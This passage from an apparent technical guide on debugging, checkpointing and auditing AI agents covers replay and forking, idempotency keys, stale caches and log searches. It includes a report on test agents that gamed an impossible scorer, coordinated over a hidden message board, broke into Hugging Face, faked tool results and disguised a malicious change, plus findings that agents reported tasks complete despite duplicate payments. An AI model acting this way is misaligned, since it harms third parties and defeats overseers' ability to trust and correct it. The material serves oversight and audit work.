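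An edit to the history must also match the state of the outside world. Deleting the refund from the history after step 7 doesn't take back the $60, so the model's next response doesn't reliably show how it would have acted if the refund had never gone out. The developer can test that by forking the run before step 7.

A failure after an edit can be as misleading as a success, because the agents may not have followed the edit. In AGDebugger, agents sometimes carried on as before despite a changed plan. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*DoVer*, 2025) used software to propose and test edits, and counted a failure as evidence against a proposed cause only if the agents had followed the edit. They could confirm or reject 30% to 60% of the proposed causes.

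Ma and colleagues found that several different edits can repair the same failure, so even an edit that clearly works may not reveal the original cause. The wrong refund might disappear if the prompt defined a duplicate, if the lookup tool warned that the order numbers differed, or if the harness compared them. The developer has to test these fixes on other accounts to choose between them. For instance, a rule that duplicates must share an order number would fail a customer who accidentally created two orders by pressing the "buy" button twice.

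### Searching a recorded trace instead

Some practitioners think stepping is the wrong approach for agents. The tianpan.co blog post *The Agent Debugger Has No Breakpoints* points out that a fault may never recur when a developer sets a breakpoint and reruns the agent. Long runs can also contain about 2,000 spans, with tools and sub-agents working in parallel. The post recommends searching the recorded trace along a timeline, as in video editing, and comparing several runs side by side. It gives no supporting data, but we can test its main points separately.

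A developer who restarts a run from the beginning may not see the same fault again. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, the developer will need ten new runs on average to see it once, whereas the trace of the failed run already contains it. Reproducing the fault is less of a problem if the developer can resume from a checkpoint just before it, because the earlier steps then stay the same. The next model response may still differ, so the developer may need a few attempts.

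Searching also suits long runs better than stepping does. At five seconds per halt, stepping through 2,000 spans would take almost three hours, even with only one halt per span. The 38 halts in the refund run would take about three minutes. If the developer already suspects the refunds, breakpoints before the three refund calls would be enough. Stepping is therefore slow mainly when the run is long and the developer doesn't know where to look.

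Pausing can hide a fault when agents work in parallel. Suppose two agents look up the same account before either has issued a refund, and both then refund the same charge. If a developer pauses one agent before its lookup, the lookup result will already include the other agent's refund, and the paused agent may not issue a second one. A recorded trace preserves the original order of events.

Experiments show that a good display of recorded runs helps, but they don't compare it with stepping. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared their own viewer with an existing dashboard by having eight people use both to answer questions about recorded runs. With the new viewer, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from one person who scored 50% with the dashboard. Most questions required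 looking something up, such as how the agent had spent its time, which is easier than working out why a run failed.

In *TraceView*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked five researchers about a viewer that draws a code-repairing agent's run as a graph. All five rated it more efficient than raw logs, but the study did not measure their speed or accuracy. At least one gave the lowest possible score for being able to interpret the graph without guessing.

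The first part of the AGDebugger study comes closest to directly testing whether editing a run helps people find its faults. Participants described the errors no better when they could go back and edit messages than when they could only read them. With six participants and 15 minutes per run, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that reading a recorded run is often enough to find where it went wrong.

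Comparing several recorded runs can narrow the search further if the viewer lines them up correctly. The lookup of account B may be the third event in one run and the ninth in another, so matching events by position would not work. *InconLens* (2026) instead matches runs by the information the agent has obtained. With the refund agent, a developer could compare the runs that refunded customer B with those that didn't, starting where the agent had obtained both order numbers in each run.

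Such a comparison can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. If the wrong refunds all came after a long prompt, the length might have caused them, or the cause might be the number of orders, since customers with many orders may have longer prompts. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue, reading finished runs can't separate a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. To confirm a cause, the developer has to edit a run and compare it with unedited ones, so it makes sense to search the trace for a suspicious step first, then fork the run there and test the edit several times.

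Stepping is probably most useful for bugs in the harness, because that part of the agent is ordinary code. A developer can replace the model with fixed responses so that the same fault occurs every time. *AI2Apps* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early debugger that could do this and also step through an agent's components one by one. Eight volunteers had to restore the missing prompts of a story-writing agent, half of them with the debugger. The debugger reduced token use by about 90% and calls to outside services by about 80%, but Pang and colleagues did not report whether it helped people find more faults.

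In the refund example, a developer could save the model's response from step 6 and run it through the harness repeatedly with a mock payment tool. By stepping through the code, the developer could check that the harness halts before a $60 refund and that a refusal prevents the payment.

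## Saving, restoring and forking a run

Developers use checkpoints to return an agent to the middle of a run and test an edit from there. Operators also rely on them after a server crash, as do users whose agent has overwritten the wrong files, but checkpoints usually restore less than people expect.

### What a checkpoint holds

LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each round of its graph. According to LangChain, each checkpoint contains the agent's variables (usually including the messages), the names of the next nodes to run, the run's settings, and details of any error or interrupt. A graph with two nodes in a row produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. If several nodes run in parallel and one fails, LangGraph keeps the results of the others and reruns only the failed one.

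A sandbox snapshot works at a lower level, by copying the files in the sandbox, the isolated machine or container where an agent works. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions tools such as CRIU that can also save running processes.

| State | LangGraph checkpoint | Sandbox snapshot | What can happen if it isn't restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and variables | Yes, if they are part of the graph's state | Only if the harness runs inside the sandbox | The model continues from the wrong history |
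| Files | No | Yes | The files no longer match what the model last read |
| Running processes | No | With some tools | An old program keeps changing files |
| Memory kept between runs | Only if it is part of the graph's state | Only if it is stored in the sandbox | A later run loads notes from the abandoned attempt |
| The inference server's cache | No | No, unless the model runs there too | The model may act on deleted text |
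| The outside world | No | No | The agent may repeat a payment |

A coding agent therefore needs both kinds of copy, taken at the same point in the run. Most turns leave nothing that a recovery would need, so copying the whole sandbox after every turn would be wasteful. Shah and Kathrotia cite *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which takes snapshots only after turns that change files or processes.

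### Replay and fork in LangGraph

To go back, a developer finds a checkpoint in the run's history and invokes the graph with its ID.

1. LangGraph loads the saved state. Nodes before the checkpoint don't run again, because the state already contains their results.
2. Nodes after the checkpoint do run again, including their model calls and tool calls, which may return different results.
3. Any interrupt after the checkpoint fires again.
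4. The new steps form a new branch, and the original history stays intact.

LangChain calls this a replay if the state is unchanged and a fork if the developer edits the state first. The current documentation says that everything after the checkpoint runs again, although an older guide said that LangGraph would not re-execute steps it had already executed. "Replay" is a misleading name because it suggests playing back a recording. A developer who replays the refund run just to review it could send a second refund. Reading the saved history is safe because it executes nothing.

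To fork a run, the developer calls `update_state` on a checkpoint. LangGraph saves the edited state as a new checkpoint in the same thread and leaves the old one alone. Several details can cause trouble:

- **Some fields combine values.** If a list is set to append, writing a corrected version adds it to the old one, so the wrong entries are still there.
- **LangGraph treats an edit as the output of a node.** It then continues with the node that comes next. It normally infers which node to use, but after parallel steps the developer may have to name one.
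- **A graph inside another graph has no checkpoints of its own by default.** If the lookup, refund and email all happen in the inner graph, the developer can't return to a point between the refund and the email, and restoring the run repeats all three.

A replay that starts after an interrupt skips the approval. In the corrected refund code from the section on pausing, the checkpoint between `review_refund` and `pay_refund` already contains the answer "approve", so each replay from it would pay the refund again without asking anyone.

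### Refunds after a restore

Suppose the server crashes just after step 3 of the refund run, when customer A has already received $40. If an operator restores the checkpoint from before `issue_refund`, the agent's history will no longer include the payment, and the agent will probably send it again.

A fork can also leave a false record even when the new branch behaves correctly. Suppose a developer notices the wrong refund after step 7 and forks the run from step 5 with the rule about order numbers. The agent no longer refunds customer B, and its closing message mentions only the refunds to customers A and C. An auditor who reads only this branch won't find the $60 that customer B received in the original run.

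Agents often repeat an action when they don't know whether the first attempt worked. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome of each uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation got lost, 46% after a timeout, and 24% when another agent took over or the agent restarted. These rates apply only when the outcome is uncertain, which is less common in ordinary work.

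Single-use approval tokens did not prevent this, because the system rejected the used token but issued a new one for every repeated request.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries it out only once. Stripe, a payment company, returns the original result if it receives the same key with the same details, and rejects the request if the details have changed. If the harness sent customer A's refund request with a key and repeated the request with the same key after the restore, customer A would still receive only $40.

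*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much keys help. The study used six simulated services, including billing and email, and made some requests fail in ways that left the outcome unclear. A ledger hidden from the agents recorded what had happened. Four models faced the same faults under two conditions. In one, only two of the 11 kinds of request that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key, and in the other, all 11 did.

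| Fault | Duplicates with keys on two kinds of request | Duplicates with keys on all |
|---|---|---|
| The request succeeded, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The request succeeded, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request timed out and took effect later | 61% | 9% |
| A batch of requests timed out halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

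Without keys, a careful agent can check whether the first request worked before trying again. In a larger comparison, six leading models did this reliably enough to duplicate only 0.5% of requests whose reply was lost, compared with 18% for two weaker models. But checking fails if the original request is still on its way. The same six models then produced duplicates 56% of the time.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem. Suppose a refund request times out. The request may be lost or only delayed, and the account looks the same in both cases until a delayed request arrives. An agent that eventually resends a lost request will therefore also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

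Waiting works only if the longest possible delay is known. In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking completed 84% of tasks without a duplicate and took about 50 simulated minutes per task. When the harness attached keys to every request, they completed 94% and took 1.5 minutes per task.

Nearly all the remaining failures with keys happened because the first and second requests carried different keys or the first had none. Li examined repeats of requests that were still on their way. In 432 cases the agent reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

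The harness should therefore create the key, and the key has to come out the same after a restore. Some obvious choices don't meet this condition:

| Basis for the key | When it changes |
|---|---|
| A random number generated in `pay_refund` | At every replay of that node |
| The exact text of the tool call | When the model words the request differently |
| The approval number | When the restored run asks for a new approval |
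| The number of the charge to be refunded | Never, as long as the shop keeps its billing records |

The charge number is the best basis for a full refund's key. If the shop sometimes refunds a charge in two parts, the key must also identify the part, or the payment company will reject the second one.

A repeated call can escape detection because the model may word it differently. The same refund can appear as "$60" or "60.00", and the model may identify the charge by its date in one request and by its order number in the next. Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of differently worded calls that had the same effect. Without rules for each tool, 13.9% of the pairs were not recognized as equivalent. Adding rules that convert every call to a standard form reduced this to 0.9%. The rules produced no false matches in another 324 pairs of calls with different effects.

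Keys work only if the receiver checks them, and many email services may not support them. They also don't catch mistaken requests, so the first refund to customer B would go through even with a valid key.

People overseeing an agent can't rely on it to report duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 runs where Li found at least one duplicate, the agent declared the task completed. Automatic retries hide duplicates further, because the harness repeats the call before any error reaches the model. When Li added retries like those many software libraries perform by default, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%.

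### Recorded results, staged actions and compensation

When a receiver doesn't accept keys, the harness can keep its own record of each action in a store that a restore doesn't touch. For a refund, this works as follows:

1. Before sending the refund, record the charge, the amount and the approval.
2. Mark the refund as started, then send it.
3. When the payment company replies, record the payment reference.
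4. After a restore, look up the refund before sending anything. If it succeeded, return the stored result. If it never started, send it.
5. If it started but has no result, ask the payment company. If the company can't tell, pass the case to a person.

The last step is necessary because the server may crash between the payment and the reply. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) leaves such a call marked as unknown after a restart. The software may ask the provider for a receipt if the provider supports this, but it doesn't simply repeat the call.

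Xu and colleagues built a similar record and tested it with 12,000 simulated crashes and restarts. They found no duplicate effects when the receiver honoured keys. When it didn't, some actions still happened twice because the crash came after the action but before the confirmation. The record can stop a harness from treating one approval as two, but it can't establish what happened on another company's computers.

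In LangGraph, a developer can also insert a recorded result when forking a run. If the fork starts just before `pay_refund`, the developer can write the stored payment reference into the state as that node's output. LangGraph then treats the node as finished and continues to the email step.

Staging avoids the problem by holding actions in a queue, like the one suggested earlier for refunds. If someone restores the run before the queued actions go out, the harness can discard them. Shah and Kathrotia cite *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system in which staging reduced irreversible mistakes. But the agent has to continue without knowing the real result. For example, it couldn't email a customer the payment reference, because no payment would exist yet.

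A compensating action tries to offset an earlier action. For customer B, the shop could ask for the $60 back and send an apology. The log should record the compensation as a new action with its own approval and key, because the harness could also repeat it after a restore. Compensation doesn't erase the mistake. In Li's ledger, a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

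### When a rollback restores only part of a run

AgentRewind lets a coding agent return to an earlier point when it gets stuck. Before each model call, AgentRewind saves the model's context and the files in the agent's working folder. To go back, the agent picks a checkpoint and writes a summary of what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the context and files, then adds the summary. It reuses earlier responses and tool results from its log instead of repeating the calls. It cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services.

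Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent completed 87.8% of tasks, compared with 62.2% when it could only continue from its current state. The researchers then removed one part of AgentRewind at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |
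| Files restored, context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no summary of the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than never going back. The model then works from a history that omits its later edits, although the edited files are still there. Deleting the last few messages of a coding session but keeping the files creates the same mismatch. Restoring everything without a summary also did badly, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

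In one task, an agent repaired a software library, then overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. When the agent carried on from there, it could not recreate their exact contents. Starting again restored the files but lost the repairs. AgentRewind returned the run to the point just before the overwrite, which kept the repairs and restored the files.

The 82 tasks suit this method well because Zhuang and colleagues designed them around requirements that can interfere with each other, and after each attempt a checker identified the requirement the agent had failed. In ordinary work, an agent may not notice that anything is wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests the agent chose when and how far to go back, so the results don't show how well people would choose.

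Restoring a run's messages and files may not clear old data from the inference server, the computer that runs the model. As the model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each piece of text. The server can store these values in the KV cache to avoid processing the same text again. If the harness deletes a message but the server continues from the old cache, the deleted message can still influence the next response.

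Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with seven families of openly available models. The model had to send a document to an approved recipient after reading text that named a different one, in a branch that the program had since discarded. The model received the same new text at the moment of decision in both versions of the test, but the server still had the cache from the discarded branch in one version and had rebuilt it from the remaining messages in the other.

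The document went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. When Zhang and Yang replaced only the wrong recipient's name in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, all 25 errors disappeared. This rules out cache length as the cause.

The result shows that leftover cache can change a decision, but 25 errors in 63 is not a general failure rate. Each model faced nine constructed cases, and three models made 24 of the 25 errors, while three others made none. The problem also occurs only on servers that continue a session from its old cache after a rollback. Many servers instead reuse cached values only for text that appears in the new request, which is safe.

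LangGraph's own restore function doesn't prevent the problem. Zhang and Yang used it to discard the branch and confirmed that the state was correct, but the old cache still changed the decision in 25 of 45 cases. Inspecting the restored messages would not have revealed this.

A company that runs its own server can rebuild the cache, cut off the discarded part or restore a copy from before the branch. All three fixes worked in the tests. Customers of a commercial model often can't see the cache, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest that they resend the whole prompt without a stored session, or change the prompt's opening so that the server can't match it to old values. The log should also record that the state of the cache was unknown.

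### Permissions after a restore

Restoring an old state must not bring back permissions that someone has since withdrawn. Suppose that at 10:00 the shop gives the agent permission to issue refunds, and at 12:00, after the mistake on account B, it withdraws that permission. At 14:00, a developer restores a checkpoint from 11:00. If the checkpoint stores the permission with the agent's variables, the agent can issue refunds again, although nobody has decided that it should.

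Agent libOS compares the permissions in the checkpoint with the current ones and keeps only those that appear in both, so the withdrawn permission stays withdrawn. The restored run also doesn't automatically get a permission that someone granted after 11:00, which is sensible because whoever granted it may have had a different task in mind.

Restoring a run must also not roll back the count of how often the harness has used each approval, which is another reason to keep approvals in a separate store.

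A withdrawal can also arrive at the same moment as a payment. In Xu and colleagues' design, a single record determines which came first. If the withdrawal came first, the payment can't start. Otherwise, the harness finishes the payment with the original key, because stopping halfway would leave its outcome unclear. They ran 28,200 such races across two versions of the design and found no errors.

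### Checking a restore before it happens

The harness could also refuse an unsafe restore. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes this decision. In the paper's example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, the school approves one purchase, and the agent authorises a payment to supplier R. The agent then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. If it relies only on the restored state, which predates the approval and the payment, it could ask for a second approval or pay L as well.

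Before a restore, a fork or a merge of two branches, the checker does the following:

1. It reads a record of past actions that the agent can't alter.
2. It lists every way in which the task could still finish without breaking the rules.
3. It removes any that could make a result the task still requires impossible to reach.
4. If some remain, it allows exactly those. If none do, it refuses the change and produces a proof that no safe way exists.

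Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts every change that can be made safely and rejects all others. If the task requires both suppliers to remain available, the checker rejects a fork that drops one of them, even though every action left in the fork is allowed. Two plans that are each safe alone can also be impossible to combine, if one requires approval before an action and the other requires the action before the approval.

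They also prove that a list of past calls and approvals isn't enough for an exact answer. The record must also show which calls refer to the same action. In the refund run, it would need to link the restored request to refund customer A to the refund already sent. Without that link, the harness can't distinguish a repeat from a legitimate new refund.

Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the core of the checker and its main safety guarantee. Zheng and colleagues also ran 19 software tests and measured the checker on tasks with 2 to 128 possible results. These tests show the checker follows its specification, but they don't measure how often it would help a working agent.

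The guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through the trusted software and that software starts with a list of the possible calls and their order. The refund agent, with three tools and three accounts, could probably meet these conditions. Meeting them would be much harder for a coding agent that can run any shell command, because nobody can list everything it might do next.

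## Reading logs after the run

After a run ends, an auditor can no longer pause or correct it and has only the records to work with. Sometimes the audit begins with a known harm, such as the $60 that customer B should not have received. Often there are thousands of runs and no complaint, and the auditor has to find out whether anything went wrong.

### The auditor's procedure

Suppose the shop's accountant notices the payment to customer B a month later and asks for an audit. The auditor could proceed as follows:

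1. Fix the question. "Why did customer B receive $60?" concerns one run. "How many customers received refunds in March that we didn't owe them?" concerns every run that month, and needs a definition of "owe".
2. Establish which runs and channels the logs cover. The payment company has its own list of refunds, so the auditor can look for each one in the shop's logs. A refund that appears only on the payment company's list points to a run or a tool call that nobody recorded.
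3. Build a timeline of model calls, tool calls, approvals and payments on a single clock. If the payment company's clock runs an hour behind the shop's, a refund will seem to have gone out before anyone approved it.
4. Trace each harmful action back to its inputs and approvals. Here the trail leads from the refund at step 7 to the request at step 6, the two order numbers at step 5 and the employee's approval. The auditor should then look forward, to the email at step 8 and to other runs that used the same prompt.
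5. State what the records can't establish, such as whether the employee noticed the order numbers on the screen.

The trail may cross several runs. In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, an agent saved hidden instructions to memory and followed them in a later run. In such a case, the auditor has to find and open the run in which the agent saved the instructions.

### METR's audit of the Hugging Face attack

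In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack and how the investigators reconstructed it. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

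The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and each was supposed to work alone. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

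METR and OpenAI agreed that the report would address seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and ExploitGym's role. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

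The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

For the first two visits, METR had only about 285 of these transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the search found the agents behind only three. OpenAI searched again more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

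For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run in the period that mentioned the message board. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. This was a better selection because it didn't depend on anyone's idea of what an intrusion looks like. METR sampled another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to an agent but not to a specific action. One remained unexplained.

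METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and record a bit over 90% of that activity. With a sample of 100, the 90% figure could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. The shop could do the same check by drawing 100 refunds at random from the payment company's list and looking for each one in its own logs.

The larger set also changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked the results of their own tool calls, and it couldn't reconstruct the order of events in the agents' joint projects until then.

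### Rebuilding the timeline and tracing the attack

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available, so METR estimated them. When an agent learned the time during a run, for instance by checking the computer's date, METR used that moment as a fixed point. It then spaced the actions between fixed points evenly.

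The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The test over-represents stretches of a run with many known times, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. An error of a few minutes hardly matters in an attack that lasted days, but with an error that size the timeline couldn't show whether an employee approved a refund before or after it went out.

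With the board, the transcripts and the estimated times together, METR could follow the attack from one agent to the next:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Evening of 8 July | An agent with an impossible exercise starts the main message board |
| Morning of 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them on the board |
| Early on 11 July | The same agent finds a way to upload a dataset that makes Hugging Face's server return unrelated data |
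| Later on 11 July | Another agent posts a working copy of the method, and hundreds of agents join in |
| Afternoon of 11 July | One agent manages to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| Early on 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, for reasons METR doesn't know |

Both sources were needed. The board shows what an agent posted, but not who read it or what the reader then did. An agent's transcript shows it acting on a message, but that transcript alone doesn't reveal where the idea came from.

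METR also traced who had authorised the agents' actions. Their original instructions told them to use only one specified vulnerability. Other agents sent them requests and assignments on the board, and they may have treated these as instructions. Nobody at OpenAI had given those assignments, and the agents' reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

### Using models to read the transcripts

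People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which contained several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 240 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

METR therefore had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. The investigators spot-checked the results, read many board messages themselves and looked at the passages the agents had flagged.

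METR calls these AI readers "often-unreliable", and describes several kinds of failure:

- While preparing a chart, one agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.
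- They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

The last problem involved deception by an attacking agent, which had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding title. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacking agent had "approval" from the other agents on the board. Those agents were also attackers, so an auditor would not count their permission as approval.

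GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice of independent reviewer, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. METR did not catch the model lying, but says it might have missed it. Having another company's model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check.

METR believes a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But no team had that much time, so the realistic alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread.

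### What METR could not establish

Some of the evidence was missing. Agents also communicated through other parts of the package store and through outside services. When the system reset an agent's container, it erased the most recent part of the transcript. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also end too early.

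The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack would change little even if a tenth of the activity were missing from the logs. The investigators also found only fairly mild examples of agents deceiving people, but that finding is much less certain, because a few serious cases could be in the missing activity or in transcripts that an AI reader misjudged.

METR could not test explanations of the agents' behavior by rerunning them, because most of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down and made inaccessible. The transcripts contain the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack, but the investigators could not change an instruction and see whether the model still joined.

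OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed some figures and details of the method, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing, but readers cannot check this.

METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it depends on companies inviting it in. It acknowledges that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to see the data would not depend on being invited back.

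### How well models locate the faulty step

METR's AI readers had to find relevant passages and explain them. Researchers have measured the narrower skill of reading the log of a failed run and naming the step that caused the failure.

The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs from teams of agents. Experts marked the earliest step in each log where a correction would have saved the run. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of the three original methods found that step in only 14.2% of cases. This is hardly better than guessing, which was right for 19.1% of the shorter logs and 4.2% of the longer ones in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

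Results have improved much since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked recent models to name the step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps, using the internal values a language model computes as it reads the log.

| Method | Shorter logs | Longer logs |
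|---|---|---|
| Random choice, in the comparison by Liao and colleagues | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log at once, same comparison | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Method of Liao and colleagues, also with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Ranking program of Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Best recent model asked directly by Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The last row comes from a smaller set of logs. Its percentages correspond to 33 of 63 shorter logs and 11 of 28 longer ones, so the true rate for longer logs could be from about 24% to 58%. These results are too uncertain to show that asking a recent model directly beats the specialised methods. Even the best results are wrong about half the time on shorter logs and more often on longer ones.

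The method of Liao and colleagues resembles the tracing step in the auditor's procedure. It finds the point where the failure became visible, works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, and follows those links backwards. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeated themselves without progress. From these it picks up to four suspect steps. A model then assesses whether correcting each one would have saved the run, but the method doesn't test this by rerunning anything. Without the suspects found by following links, accuracy on longer logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

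*CoLFA* (2026) also follows the links between agents and shows the model only the relevant steps. It was 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method in each of its tests, and it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. For an auditor with thousands of failed runs, the token savings may matter more than the extra accuracy.

Claude Opus 5 identified the responsible agent in 82% of the longer logs that Zheng and colleagues used, but the right step in only 36%. An auditor could use the model's answer to decide which agent's messages to read first.

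A shortlist can also be more useful than a single answer. In one set of logs from another benchmark, Jin and colleagues' program ranked the faulty step first 35.7% of the time and in its top five 78% of the time. An auditor who reads all five suggestions would find the fault in most of those runs.

Zheng and colleagues found signs that a model's internal activity can contain information about errors that its answers leave out. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen 7B, and it located the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter logs. Prompting the same model for an answer located it in 14.3% at best. Most auditors couldn't use such a classifier with a commercial model, because it requires access to the model's internals and a collection of failed runs with the faulty step marked.

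### Why these scores are hard to apply to an audit

The correct answer in Who&When is a matter of judgement, because different corrections can make the same run succeed. In the refund run, one expert might mark the request at step 6 and another might mark the unclear prompt at step 1. Canale and Soulis point out that such benchmarks score a different but equally valid answer as wrong.

High scores can also be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif (2026), who found that always naming the last step as the decisive one is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. Its accuracy falls to near chance on failures where a rerun can confirm the decisive step. Before trusting a high score, an auditor should check how often naming the last step would have been correct on the same logs.

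A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, relies less on judgement. It inserts errors into successful runs and uses replays with the same system to define the decisive step (*Repairs for Whom?*, 2026). Jin and colleagues' program found the decisive step in 91.4% of these logs after training on others from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training and judged the logs step by step, found it in 63.6%. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a random choice is right 25.7% of the time on this benchmark, so the 91.4% is a poor guide to accuracy in an ordinary audit.

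All of these tests begin with a failed run. The refund run appeared to succeed, so no one would have had a reason to look for a faulty step. Shah and Kathrotia also cite a study of code changes that passed their tests but contained security weaknesses. Judges often disagreed about the exact step where the weakness began, and disagreed most when the log kept only the final file. Keeping the intermediate versions of files would make these weaknesses easier to trace.

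### Searching many transcripts

Auditors have to find the runs that contain a fault before they can trace it. The method that takes the least effort is to search for exact text or values, like the search that found every transcript containing the name of the message board. This is fast and repeatable, but it finds only what the auditor thought to look for.

Searches work better when the log stores facts in separate fields. Shah and Kathrotia report that in tests of *Agent Flight Recorder* on artificial data, questions about safeguards and delegation got more precise results from queries on such fields than from text searches of ordinary logs. An auditor could ask for all refunds where the two charges have different order numbers, which would be awkward to write as a text search.

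Other faults need a reader that understands the text. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which can read Inspect's logs, both use language models to look through sets of transcripts for behaviour that the user describes in words. METR built its own searches of this kind and ran 12 of them over the whole collection. Each worked roughly as follows:

1. The investigators described a behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to deceive people.
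2. GPT-5.6 Sol read every part of every transcript and listed the entries that showed the behaviour.
3. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
4. Another agent read the entries with the highest ratings and a random selection of the rest, then wrote a report.

The random selection in step 4 matters because the rating can be wrong. If the agent read only the entries with a rating of 5, a person would never see a serious case that the model had rated 2.

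The wording of the question strongly affects what a log search finds. When METR searched for agents that had shown clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, it found at least 20%. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. A search for deception missed all the faked tool results, which METR found only after follow-up work and a new search. The new search still missed an agent that the investigators already knew had faked results.

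An auditor should test a model's search of the logs before relying on it. One way is to read a few dozen runs by hand, including some with known faults, and compare the results with the model's. If there are no known faults, the auditor can alter copies of old logs, for example by changing an order number so that a correct refund becomes a wrong one. A model that finds only half of the planted faults will probably miss at least half of the real ones, since real faults may be less obvious.

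### How many runs to read

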